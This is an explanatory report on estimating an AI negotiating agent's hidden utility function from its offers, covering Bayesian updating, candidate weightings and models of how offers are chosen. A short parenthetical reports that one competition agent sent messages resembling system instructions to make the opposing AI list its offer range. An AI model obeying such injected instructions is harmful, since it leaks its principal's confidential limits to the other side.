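# Estimating an AI negotiator's hidden utility function from its offers

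## What is hidden and what the offers show

An AI negotiator is a software agent, today usually a language model under instructions, that makes and answers offers for a person or firm, its principal. Large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use these agents to settle terms with suppliers (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026). Some agents work under supervision; at Maersk, for example, a human expert approves the final agreement (MIT CTL, *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*).

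Someone bargaining with an AI negotiator sees its offers and messages, but not how much each possible deal is worth to it. Researchers on automated negotiation call estimating these values "opponent modelling". Their most prominent probabilistic method is Bayesian updating, which starts with several candidate utility functions and shifts probability towards those that make the observed offers more probable.

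### A sale with three things to settle

Suppose a café owner wants an espresso machine and the supplier has handed its sales to an AI agent. They have to agree on price, delivery time and warranty. Each of these is an *issue*. The price can lie between $4,000 and $5,000, delivery can take one to four weeks, and the warranty can run for one to three years. A *package* is a complete proposal, with a value for every issue. The two sides take turns:

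| Proposed by | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Utility to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $5,000 | 4 weeks | 1 year | 1.00 |
| Buyer | $4,200 | 1 week | 3 years | 0.12 |
| Agent | $5,000 | 1 week | 1 year | 0.90 |
| Buyer | $4,600 | 1 week | 2 years | 0.51 |
| Agent | $4,800 | 1 week | 1 year | 0.78 |
| Buyer | $4,700 | 1 week | 2 years | 0.57 |

The agent accepts the last package. The buyer knows everything in this table except the right-hand column, which comes from the agent's *utility function*, a rule that gives each package a number for how good it is for the agent. Here the rule is

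utility = 0.6 × (price − 4,000)/1,000 + 0.1 × (weeks − 1)/3 + 0.3 × (3 − years)/2

Each fraction runs from 0 (worst for the seller) to 1 (best). The number in front of each fraction is a *weight*, the share of the agent's utility that depends on that issue, and the weights add up to 1. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of the field by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), describes a weighted sum of this kind as the most common assumption about utility. The sum is easy to compute, but it cannot represent cases where the worth of one issue depends on another, such as when a long warranty is riskier on a machine that was finished in a hurry.

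A *concession* is a new offer that is worth less to the agent than its previous one. The agent makes two concessions, of 0.10 and then 0.12. Its *walk-away value*, the utility below which it prefers no deal, is 0.55 in this example, so it rejects an offer worth 0.51 and accepts one worth 0.57. With one-week delivery and a two-year warranty, it would have accepted a price as low as about $4,667, so the buyer paid about $33 more than she had to.

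That $33 is the plainest reason for secrecy. A negotiator who reveals the least it will accept hands the other side the chance to force exactly that outcome, as Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, point out. (AI agents do not always keep the secret. One entrant in a competition between AI negotiators did well by sending messages that looked like system instructions and asked the other agent to list its offers from opening to final, MIT Sloan reports.)

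### What the estimate is good for

The agent gave way on delivery at once and never proposed a longer warranty itself. A common assumption in this literature is that agents concede first on the issues that matter least to them. On that assumption, the buyer can guess, correctly, that delivery carries little weight. Going from four weeks to one lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, the same as taking $167 off the price. If opening three weeks earlier is worth $400 to the buyer, fast delivery at any surcharge between $167 and $400 leaves both sides better off. Hindriks and Tykhonov note that a trade like this needs two issues on which the parties' priorities differ in opposite directions, and they cite earlier work in which the ranking of the weights, without their exact values, was typically enough to find one.

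The estimate also gives a buyer a rough idea of whether a deal is possible, and so whether to keep negotiating. If she has only $4,200 to spend, she can't reach a deal with this agent, because even the slowest delivery and the shortest warranty give the agent a utility of only 0.52. With $4,300 she can get a machine, though on poor terms (0.58 for the agent).

A principal can also use the estimated utility function to check what its own agent is pursuing. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The least capable tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for the better models. A supplier might notice such a problem before signing if it fits a utility function to its own agent's offers and compares that function with the payoffs in the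 prompt.

Knowing the other side's priorities does not guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over a car, and in some runs gave one of them a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models understood the list early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had it, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. A person with the same list may well do better, but the estimate helps only if it changes what the negotiator asks for.

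### Bayes' rule, with two candidates

A *candidate* is a utility function that the observer considers possible. In the simplest case, the candidates differ only in the walk-away price. To update on an offer using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each candidate's previous probability by the probability of that offer if the candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

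Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, work through a small case. A buyer knows that a supplier's lowest acceptable price is either $100 or $90 and has no reason to favour one over the other, so each starts at 0.5. From experience the buyer also knows that suppliers usually ask about 17% more than their limit. The supplier asks for $117. A supplier with a limit of $100 would do that with probability 0.30, one with a limit of $90 with probability 0.05. So

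P($100 | asks $117) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.150 / 0.175 ≈ 0.857

and the $90 candidate keeps the remaining 0.143. The buyer's average estimate of the limit rises from $95 to $98.57.

The starting probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, are the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability of the observed offer if that candidate were true, here 0.30 and 0.05. Likelihoods need not add up to 1. Only their ratio affects the result, so 0.60 and 0.10 would have given the same answer. The resulting probabilities, 0.857 and 0.143, are the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next offer.

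The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the 17% rule. $117 is also exactly 30% above $90, so a buyer who thought that suppliers ask for 30% over their limit would take the same offer as evidence for a limit of $90. The likelihoods are a judgement about how sellers behave, and most of the method's possible errors come from that judgement rather than from the arithmetic.

With more candidates, the posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the buyer had considered five limits, $85, $90, $95, $100 and $105, and ended up with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.05. The limits from $90 to $100 hold 0.90 of the probability, so that range is a 90% *credible interval*, a range that holds the true value with a stated posterior probability. In the two-candidate case, neither price reaches 0.90 alone, so a 90% interval has to include both.

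### From one price to several issues

Zeng and Sycara then simulated 500 bargains over a single price from 0 to 100, with a probability for each of the 101 possible limits. They scored each deal by how evenly it split the gains, up to a maximum of 0.25. The average score was 0.22 when both sides learned and 0.18 when neither did. When only the buyer learned, the score fell to 0.15, although the buyer himself did better than when both learned. Ten years later, in 2008, Hindriks and Tykhonov extended the approach to several issues. They used a fixed set of candidates for the weights and for the values within each issue, and assumed that the other side concedes over time. By 2015, Baarslag and colleagues had counted more than 2,000 papers on automated negotiation and found that most models of the other side still relied on the same few learning techniques.

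*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2008 approach for offers and adds a language model that turns remarks, such as "this issue is important", into signals with their own likelihood. In a six-party negotiation over a sports facility, the average squared error of the estimated scores fell from 189 with offers alone to 159 with offers and remarks, though offers alone did better for one of the five parties whose scores were estimated. The method assumes that remarks are broadly truthful, which may not hold in a negotiation.

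One negotiation supplies so little evidence that any extra helps. Hindriks and Tykhonov put the typical length at about 5 to 30 moves and note that a single bid carries little information. According to Baarslag and colleagues, older software agents could exchange thousands of bids in under a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten. Language-model negotiators seem to be closer to people, or even briefer. Those tested by Liang and Xu needed 2.98 rounds on average. Their prompts disclosed the payoff formulas and kept only the buyer's demand information private, which probably shortened the talks, but three rounds of alternating offers give an observer only one or two proposals from the other side. The espresso agent made three proposals. The buyer would have to assume a lot in advance to use them to work out two weights (the third follows, since they add up to 1), how utility changes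 within each issue, the walk-away value and the pace of concession.

### Three meanings of "what the agent wants"

"What an AI agent wants" can refer to at least three things, and these can differ. So far, this report has treated the agent's utility function as a single definite thing hidden from view, which is a tolerable simplification for a human seller who bargains for herself.

An AI negotiator's hidden utility function can mean the payoffs its principal gave it in the prompt, such as a minimum price of $4,500 or a table of points for each warranty length. It can also mean the principal's real interests, which the instructions may capture badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent bought its principal a snowboard that he already owned. Liang and Xu describe a subtler gap between a firm's real cost of delay and how patient it tells its agent to be. In their experiment, the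 patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the gains were divided. An observer who infers from the offers that the firm has a low cost of delay may therefore have learned only how patient the agent was told to be.

A model can also have stable leanings of its own. Liang and Xu gave models from three providers a common style of prompt and let each bargain against a copy of itself. Buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen, and that order held when the researchers restricted the agents to numerical offers. The provider is only a rough guide, since buyers' shares ranged from 53% to 91% across the Qwen models. Still, differences this large under similar prompts are hard to attribute to anyone's instructions.

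Offers are most directly evidence of whatever drives the agent's choices, which may be a mixture of these things or something else. Cosentino and colleagues knew the true payoffs in their car negotiations because they had assigned each agent private weights over ten contract terms. The final agreements followed the first price named by either side much more closely than they followed those weights. Weights inferred from the offers alone would therefore have described the agents' behaviour fairly well but their instructions poorly. The agents also tended to move towards what they believed the other side valued, so the early concession on delivery in the espresso machine negotiation could mean that delivery costs the supplier little, or that the agent noticed the buyer had asked for one week and tried to please her.

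For this reason, it is safer to treat the utility function as a compact summary that predicts offers than as a thing inside the agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) similarly defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the observed history and returns a prediction about that agent. Three weights and a walk-away value are a good summary if they predict which packages the agent will propose or accept next, whether or not anyone wrote those numbers down. If the agent reliably trades fast delivery for $167, the café owner can use that for many purposes without knowing why. The reason matters when she wants to predict what the agent will do under a new prompt, or what the supplier would say if she phoned and asked for a person. For that she needs evidence besides the offers, such as the agent's instructions or the phone call itself.

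## Listing the candidate utility functions

Bayes' rule moves probability between the candidates on a list but never adds one, so the observer must first choose which utility functions to consider at all. The usual candidates are weighted sums like the one in the espresso sale. Their general form is

U(x) = w₁e₁(x₁) + w₂e₂(x₂) + … + wₙeₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢeᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a package, xᵢ is its value for issue i, and wᵢ is the weight of that issue. The function eᵢ, the issue's *value shape*, turns xᵢ into a score from 0 to 1. For the espresso supplier's price, for example, eᵢ is (price − 4,000)/1,000. The weights add up to 1, so U also runs from 0 to 1. A candidate consists of a weight and a value shape for each issue.

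### What the numbers mean

The zero point and the unit of utility are conventions. Doubling all the agent's utilities and adding 3 to each would not change how it ranks the packages. The 0-to-1 scale puts the agent's worst package at 0 and its best at 1. For the supplier, $1,000 is worth 0.6, so the scale spans about $1,667. The buyer could write the same function in dollars.

Rescaling the agent's utility function doesn't change how differences within it compare. On any scale, delivering three weeks earlier lowers the agent's utility as much as taking $167 off the price. But the buyer can't compare the agent's utility with her own. Suppose the agreed package scores 0.57 on the estimated function and 0.70 on the buyer's. She can't conclude that she got the better deal, because each number only places the package between one side's worst and best packages, and her range might be worth $500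 or $5,000. More offers won't help, since they carry no information about how the two scales line up. Many economists have argued that nobody can compare two people's utilities at all, as Narens and Luce (1983) recount. The buyer can still compare dollar amounts, as long as she remembers that a dollar may not matter equally to both sides.

Adding the two utilities together runs into the same problem, unless both are measured in the same units. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, study a game in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately values one good at 5 points per package, another at 4 and the third at 3. Their program picks the division with the highest total of its own points and the other camper's expected points. Adding the points makes sense here because both campers earn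 the same kind.

Weights depend on the ranges of the issues, too. If the parties had limited the price to between $4,000 and $4,500, the full price range would be worth half as much to the supplier. Its weights would then be 0.43 for price, 0.14 for delivery and 0.43 for warranty, even though it would value each dollar as much as before. Anyone who reuses weights from an earlier deal has to convert them to the new ranges.

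### Rankings and value shapes

Hindriks and Tykhonov wanted a list of candidate utility functions broad enough to cover an unfamiliar agent but small enough that a few bids could show which candidate fits. They built it in three steps.

They began with every possible ranking of the issues by importance. They turned each ranking into weights with the formula

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

where n is the number of issues and rᵢ is the rank, from 1 for the least important issue to n for the most important. The ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the weights add up to 1. With three issues, the weights are always 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the six rankings differ only in which issue gets which.

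Next, the researchers listed the shapes that each issue's scores could take. A *rising* shape gives higher scores to higher values, as with price for a seller. A *falling* shape gives higher scores to lower values, as with price for a buyer. A *peaked* shape scores highest at a value inside the range and falls in a straight line on both sides, as with the quantity of goods a shop wants to stock. Each position of the peak counts as a separate shape, so delivery in one, two, three or four weeks has four shapes: rising, falling, a peak at two weeks and a peak at three.

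Finally, they combined every ranking with every choice of shapes. If each issue has m shapes, the list contains n! × mⁿ candidates:

| Issues | Rankings (n!) | Candidates, 3 shapes per issue | Candidates, 5 shapes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 162 | 750 |
| 5 | 120 | 29,160 | 375,000 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about 214 billion | about 35 trillion |

An ordinary laptop can update a few hundred thousand candidates almost instantly, so listing every candidate is practical for five issues but not for ten.

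The ranking formula keeps the list short by fixing the sizes of the weights in advance, which can cost a buyer money. The espresso supplier's true weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for warranty and 0.1 for delivery, but the candidate with the correct ranking has 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Under that candidate, delivering three weeks faster is as bad for the agent as a $333 discount, twice the true figure. A buyer who would pay up to $400 for faster delivery still finds the trade but may offer too much, while a buyer who would pay $250 misses it. Averaging over several rankings doesn't fix this, because no candidate gives any of the three issues a weight above 0.5, and with ten issues the maximum falls to 0.18.

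Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that the average of two simple function shapes can come close to a more complicated one. This works while both shapes keep a fair share of the probability. As offers accumulate, though, the posterior usually settles on a single shape, and the average then comes close to that shape alone.

### Updating one issue at a time

For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov replaced complete candidates with a *factored* version, in which each issue has its own list of possible weights (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) and its own list of shapes, with a separate probability for each entry. When an offer arrives, the observer starts with one issue, say warranty, and uses the current average weights and scores for all the others. She calculates the offer's utility for each possible warranty weight, then updates that weight's probability according to how close the utility is to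 the one she expects the agent to aim for. She does the same for the warranty shapes and then for the other issues, always using the averages from before the offer so that the order of the issues doesn't affect the result. With eleven weights and five shapes per issue, ten issues need only 160 probabilities.

This method loses the correlations between the issues' weights. Suppose the offers leave two rankings equally probable. The first gives price a weight of 1/2 and warranty 1/6, and the second swaps them. Delivery has a weight of 1/3 in both. The observer doesn't know whether price or warranty matters more, but she knows that their weights sum to 2/3. The factored version stores only that each of these two weights is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/6. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/4 to both being 1/2 and another 1/4 to both being 1/6, although she had ruled out both cases. It still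 gives the correct average weights, but it misstates the uncertainty about the utility of whole packages.

Hindriks and Tykhonov accept that the approximation may make learning worse, and their tests are loosely consistent with that. In a five-issue job negotiation, only the agents with the full list reached a deal close to the efficient frontier, the set of packages where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In a ten-issue labour negotiation with 7,128,000 possible packages, the factored agents still got the best final deal, but their offers along the way were only about as efficient as those of a rival that treated all issues as equally important. Because the two tests used different negotiations as well as different methods, they don't show how much of the decline came from the factoring. Even so, several entrants in an annual competition for negotiating agents used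 the approach, according to Baarslag and colleagues.

### Continuous weights and short lists

An observer can avoid the cap on weights by allowing any positive weights that add up to 1. The usual prior is then a *Dirichlet distribution*, which spreads probability over all such sets of weights. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) chose it for this property in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*. The distribution has one parameter per issue, and setting every parameter to 1 makes all sets of weights equally probable, as in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). For three issues, this uniform prior gives a 75% probability that one of them has a weight above 0.5, which the ranking formula does not allow.

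An observer cannot update infinitely many candidates one by one, so it works with a sample. In the simplest method, the observer draws a few thousand sets of weights from the prior and treats each as a candidate. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a similar program, which generates a fixed number of candidates that each combine weights with rising, falling or peaked shapes. When there are many issues, most random draws fit the offers badly. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* is more efficient because it moves through the possible weights in small steps, sampling more often where the posterior is higher. The observer can then calculate averages and intervals directly from the sampled weights. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, use a fast variant to learn a person's value function from rankings.

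Making all weights equally probable is a stronger assumption than it looks. With ten issues, this prior gives only a 2% probability that one of them makes up more than half of the agent's utility. If the buyer splits the warranty into length and coverage, the expected weight of price falls from 1/3 to 1/4, though nothing about the supplier has changed. Someone who expects price to dominate can raise its parameter to 3 and keep delivery and warranty at 1 each, which makes the expected weight of price 0.6.

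At the other extreme, the observer can write down a handful of complete profiles. For the espresso supplier, these might be a firm with stock to clear, a firm short of repair staff and a firm that cares about little except price. Albrecht and Stone report that if the list includes the true profile or a similar one, the observer can often use the posterior to identify it after only a few observations. In the camping game, Cui and Lin need six candidates, one for each order of the three goods. The list is certain to include the true profile because the game assigns each player one of these orders. Cui and Lin suggest continuous weights for larger negotiations, and they don't claim that real preferences are this simple.

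For three to five issues, sampled weights seem the best default today. They take little more computing than the ranking list and allow one issue to dominate. A short list is better when the observer has good reason to trust it, such as experience with many similar suppliers.

### Where the prior comes from

The observer can infer many of the shapes from the agent's role. A seller, for example, almost always prefers a higher price. If the observer knows the shape for every issue, a ten-issue ranking list shrinks from 35 trillion candidates to 3.6 million. But she should be careful about ruling shapes out completely, because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, and a candidate that starts at 0 stays at 0. A supplier with a full warehouse may prefer to deliver early, and a buyer who gave that preference a 5% probability at the start can still discover it.

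Published terms help with the weights. Suppose the supplier's website sells an extra year of warranty for $300. The year presumably costs the supplier less than that, so the weight of the warranty should be at most 0.6 times that of price. The true ratio in the example is 0.5. (The ranking formula would give 0.67 for the correct ranking, so a buyer who combined the two would throw out the right order.)

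Past deals are the most direct source of candidates. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method that estimates issue weights from earlier negotiations, which leaves fewer candidates to consider. A buyer negotiating with a repeat supplier can use the posterior from one deal as the prior for the next, as Grillo and Zappalà do between sessions with the same person. The buyer should widen that prior first, because the supplier may have changed the agent's instructions or underlying model since the last deal.

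An observer with no past deals to study can ask a language model for a first guess at the utility function. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a model estimate how consumers make trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They asked for amounts of money because utility has no natural unit, then converted the answers into a prior. Across seven sets of consumer choices, this prior predicted a person's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior, without data on any of that person's earlier choices. On most datasets, a description of the task alone helped almost as much as details about the person. However, the ranges the model gave as plausible were far too narrow, and the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold. Arcanjo and colleagues studied people choosing from menus, not agents making strategic offers, so a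 buyer who uses this method should probably widen the ranges at least as much.

It isn't clear how much the prior affects the final deal. Hindriks and Tykhonov gave one learning agent knowledge of the negotiation beforehand and another none. In a four-issue test, both reached deals with a utility of 0.83 for themselves and 0.76 for the other side. But Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which the prior had lasting effects on an agent's payoffs. When an agent makes only two or three offers, the observer has little evidence to correct a bad prior.

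### When the true function is not on the list

All the lists so far consist of weighted sums, in which each issue contributes separately. Suppose instead that two issues matter to the supplier only together. It can rush a machine at no real cost, and it can give a three-year warranty on a carefully built machine at no real cost. A long warranty on a rushed machine, however, costs it $600 in repairs:

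| Cost to the supplier | 1-year warranty | 3-year warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 4 weeks | $0 | $0 |
| Delivery in 1 week | $0 | $600 |

In any weighted sum, two changes together cost exactly as much as the two changes separately. A buyer who has seen the agent make each concession for free would therefore expect both together to cost $0, when they actually cost $600. Even if she knew the costs of all four combinations (neither concession, the first alone, the second alone, and both), the closest weighted sum by least squares would put them at −$150, $150, $150 and $450. Each figure is off by $150, and each concession appears to cost $300 even though either one alone is free.

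The posterior doesn't show whether the list contains the true utility function, since the probabilities add up to 1 either way. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure in robots that learn from physical corrections. If a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further away from her, but distance from people is not among the objectives on the robot's list, the robot changes its behaviour in some way she didn't intend. Keeping a full probability distribution over the objectives doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that such methods treat the push as evidence about which objective is correct, without checking whether any of them is. A posterior of 95% for one candidate is therefore conditional on the list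 being good enough.

The buyer can extend the list with terms for pairs of issues. One version, from *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023), adds a coefficient for each pair, multiplied by the smaller of the two issue scores. If fast delivery and a long warranty each score 1 and their alternatives score 0, the smaller score is 1 only when the package has both, so a single coefficient of −$600 reproduces the table exactly. The coefficient can also be positive, for pairs that are worth more together than apart, such as Baarslag and colleagues' example of a left and a right shoe.

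Adding a term for every pair of issues would be a mistake. Five issues have 10 pairs and ten have 45, which is far too many to estimate from a few offers. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) describes a model that can include a term for any group of issues but uses only a limited set of them. A buyer can choose the groups by asking which issues are connected in practice, as delivery and warranty are when rushed work needs more repairs. She can then copy each of her weighted sums, add the delivery–warranty term to the copies, and give the copies a combined prior of perhaps 20%. If the agent grants fast delivery and a long warranty separately but refuses them together at the same price, the copies will become more probable.

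## Scoring an offer against each candidate

A utility function describes how much the agent values each package, but it doesn't determine which package the agent will propose. A seller that prefers high prices might open at $5,000 and stay there for a week, or open at the price it expects to get. To calculate a likelihood, the observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent turns utilities into offers.

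The agent's second offer in the espresso sale shows how much this assumption matters. The agent opened with $5,000, four weeks and a one-year warranty, then changed only the delivery time, to one week. Two candidates differ in the weight they give delivery, which is 0.1 in the first (the true figure) and 0.3 in the second. The new offer is worth 0.90 to the agent under the first candidate and 0.70 under the second. Depending on the assumption, this single offer favours the first candidate by 20 to 1 or by as little as 1.3 to 1.

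### A falling target

Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the agent starts with its best package and lowers its aim as the deadline approaches. In each round it has a *target utility*, u′(t), and a candidate scores well if the offer's utility under that candidate is close to the target:

P(offer | candidate) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(U(offer) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

This *concession model* is a normal curve centred on the target. Its spread, σ, sets how far the observer expects offers to stray from the target. By default, Hindriks and Tykhonov use u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t, where t is 0 for the agent's first offer, so the target for the second offer is 0.95. The offer's utility differs from this target by 0.05 under the first candidate and by 0.25 under the second. With σ = 0.1, the offer is e³ ≈ 20 times as probable under the first candidate as under the second.

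That ratio is very sensitive to σ, falling to 2.1 at σ = 0.2 and rising to about 163,000 at σ = 0.05. A small σ speeds up learning, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a value can produce wrong results. If delivery really had a weight of 0.3 and the agent had conceded faster than expected, an observer using σ = 0.05 would be almost certain of the wrong candidate after one offer.

The assumed pace of concession also feeds straight into the weights. Of all possible delivery weights, 0.05 fits the second offer best, because the model expects the agent to give up 0.05 per round. An observer who had assumed a drop of 0.2 would have found a weight of 0.2. The offer reveals that the agent gave way on delivery, while the size of the concession comes from the formula. (The opening offer reveals nothing about the weights. In a weighted sum, the agent's best package has the best value on every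 issue whatever the weights are, so the first offer can only help with the value shapes.)

Real agents can be far from a straight line. Shymanski (2025), in *ChargingBoul*, describes a program that came second in a 2022 competition between negotiating agents. Its target is

u′(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

where t is now the share of the available time that has passed, m is the lowest utility the program aims for and E controls how late it concedes. With the default values, m = 0.5 and E = 0.1, the target is still 0.9995 halfway through. It is 0.83 after 90% of the time and 0.5 at the end. A straight line between the same endpoints would be at 0.75 by the halfway point. An observer who assumed that line would look for candidates under which the agent had already given up a quarter of its utility, and would greatly overstate the weight of whatever issues it had varied.

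ChargingBoul also picks its offers at random from a band around the target, partly to make its strategy harder to detect. The band quadruples in width over the negotiation. If the offers spread evenly over the band, a suitable σ at the widest setting Shymanski mentions would be about 0.03 at the start and 0.12 at the end, so no single value fits the whole negotiation.

Other agents' targets can change suddenly. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a pricing model sets the shape of the concession curve from market conditions, and an outside system can update it mid-negotiation. A sudden generous offer from such an agent may only reflect a drop in freight rates.

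The formula has another, more technical flaw. It gives the probability of an offer at a certain utility, but the observer has seen one particular package. If 40 packages are worth about 0.95 under one candidate and only 4 are under another, each of the 40 should be less probable than each of the 4. To correct for this, the observer can divide the height of the curve for the offered package by the total of the heights for all available packages. If the agent's only options in the second round had been to repeat its opening offer or switch to fast delivery, the probability of switching would be 0.50 under the first candidate and 0.047 under the second, a ratio of 11 instead of 20.

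### Better packages more often

The *choice model* drops the schedule. It assumes only that the agent proposes better packages more often:

P(x | candidate) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

where the sum runs over all the packages y that the agent could have proposed. The *consistency parameter* β sets how much more often. For three packages with utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probabilities are:

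| Utility | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, so its offers carry no information about its utility function. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always proposing its best package. For a given β, the ratio of two packages' probabilities depends only on the difference in their utilities. With β = 10, a package whose utility is 0.1 higher than another's is always e ≈ 2.7 times as probable.

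Offers don't determine β and the scale of the utilities separately, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Heiss describes the same limit in economists' choice models, which have to fix the scale by convention. On the 0-to-1 scale, β = 10 means the supplier is 2.7 times as likely to propose a package worth 0.1 more. In dollars, where the supplier's scale spans about $1,667, the same behaviour gives β = 0.006. A high β therefore doesn't indicate how strongly the agent wants a deal.

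Baarslag and colleagues describe an older variant that uses utilities instead of their exponentials, so a package's probability is its utility divided by the sum of all utilities. The three packages above would have probabilities of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. This variant has no consistency parameter to choose, but its probabilities depend on where the observer sets zero utility. Adding 1 to every utility changes them to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, although the preferences are the same. The same change leaves the exponential version's probabilities unaffected.

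When a candidate utility function is a weighted sum over issues and every combination of values is available, the sum over all packages factors into a product of short sums, one per issue. In the labour negotiation, which has 7,128,000 packages, computing it takes about 50 exponentials per candidate.

The choice model's main weakness is that it doesn't account for concessions. With β = 10 and the same two options as before, it gives the espresso agent's second offer a probability of 0.27 if delivery has a weight of 0.1 and 0.047 if the weight is 0.3. The ratio of 5.7 correctly favors the 0.1 candidate, but even under that candidate the agent has a 73% probability of repeating its opening offer. An agent that concedes steadily will look more and more erratic. One fix is to limit the sum to packages near the target utility, which reintroduces the concession schedule.

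The observer also has to know which packages the agent could have proposed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this problem in robots that learn what people want from their choices. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and paying more for fewer peanuts.

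In simulations of four small grid worlds, a robot inferred a person's goal from her choice among a set of options. When the robot's assumed set was too small but still contained the person's best option, the robot tended to become overconfident. When the set was too large, it tended to become underconfident. In the typical run, neither error changed what the robot did. The damage was greatest when the real and assumed sets each contained options that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the assumed set. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looked like the worst possible one for her true goal, and the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

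The café owner could easily make this mistake. Suppose she doesn't know that the supplier limits its agent to offering a one-year warranty. One candidate gives warranty length no weight, and another gives it 0.3. If she thinks one, two and three years were all available, each one-year offer has a probability of 0.33 under the first candidate and 0.79 under the second (with β = 10). After three offers, the second is 13 times as probable as the first, on the warranty evidence alone. With the correct set of options, each offer has a probability of 1 under both candidates, so the three offers provide no evidence about the weight on warranty length.

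### Weighing the chance of acceptance

A capable negotiator doesn't propose a package only because it likes it. It also considers whether the other side will agree. In the *strategic model*, the value of proposing package x is

V(x) = p(x)U(x) + (1 − p(x))U₀

where p(x) is the agent's estimate of the probability that the buyer accepts and U₀ is its utility without a deal. The observer puts V in place of U in the choice model.

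In *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues used this rule to choose proposals. In their game, one player suggests a swap of coloured tiles and the other can only accept or refuse. From 192 games between people, their program learned how acceptance depends on the responder's own gain, the joint gain and how the two players compare. It models the responder as accepting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is a weighted sum of these factors, which allows for people sometimes acting against their own preferences. The program then proposed the swap with the highest expected score, and it did better than human players and two programs based on game theory. An observer of an AI negotiator uses the same rule to infer the utilities from the proposal.

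Suppose the agent thinks the buyer will accept the three packages from before, worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If ending without a deal is worth 0.55 to the agent, the expected values of proposing them are 0.62, 0.675 and 0.595, so it should propose its second-favourite package. If ending without a deal is worth only 0.2, the expected values are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.56, so it should propose its least favourite. An observer who used the plain choice model would misread each proposal as a sign that the agent prefers that package, because the observer can't tell from an offer alone whether it reflects what the agent wants or what it believes the buyer will accept.

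This changes the reading of the espresso agent's second offer. The buyer had just asked for one-week delivery. Suppose the agent thought that matching her request would raise the chance of acceptance from 0.1 to 0.4. With no deal worth 0.55, repeating the opening offer has a value of 0.595. Switching to fast delivery has a value of 0.69 if the weight of delivery is 0.1 and 0.61 if it is 0.3. The switch pays either way, so it hardly distinguishes the two candidates:

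| Assumption | Probability of the switch if delivery has weight 0.1 | If it has weight 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession model, σ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 11 |
| Choice model, β = 10 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 5.7 |
| Strategic model, β = 10 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.3 |

The buyer can't see p(x), but she knows what she has asked for. Baarslag and colleagues describe a widely used rule of thumb that the package most similar to the other side's latest offer is most likely to be accepted. She could therefore assume that p(x) rises with x's similarity to her own last offer.

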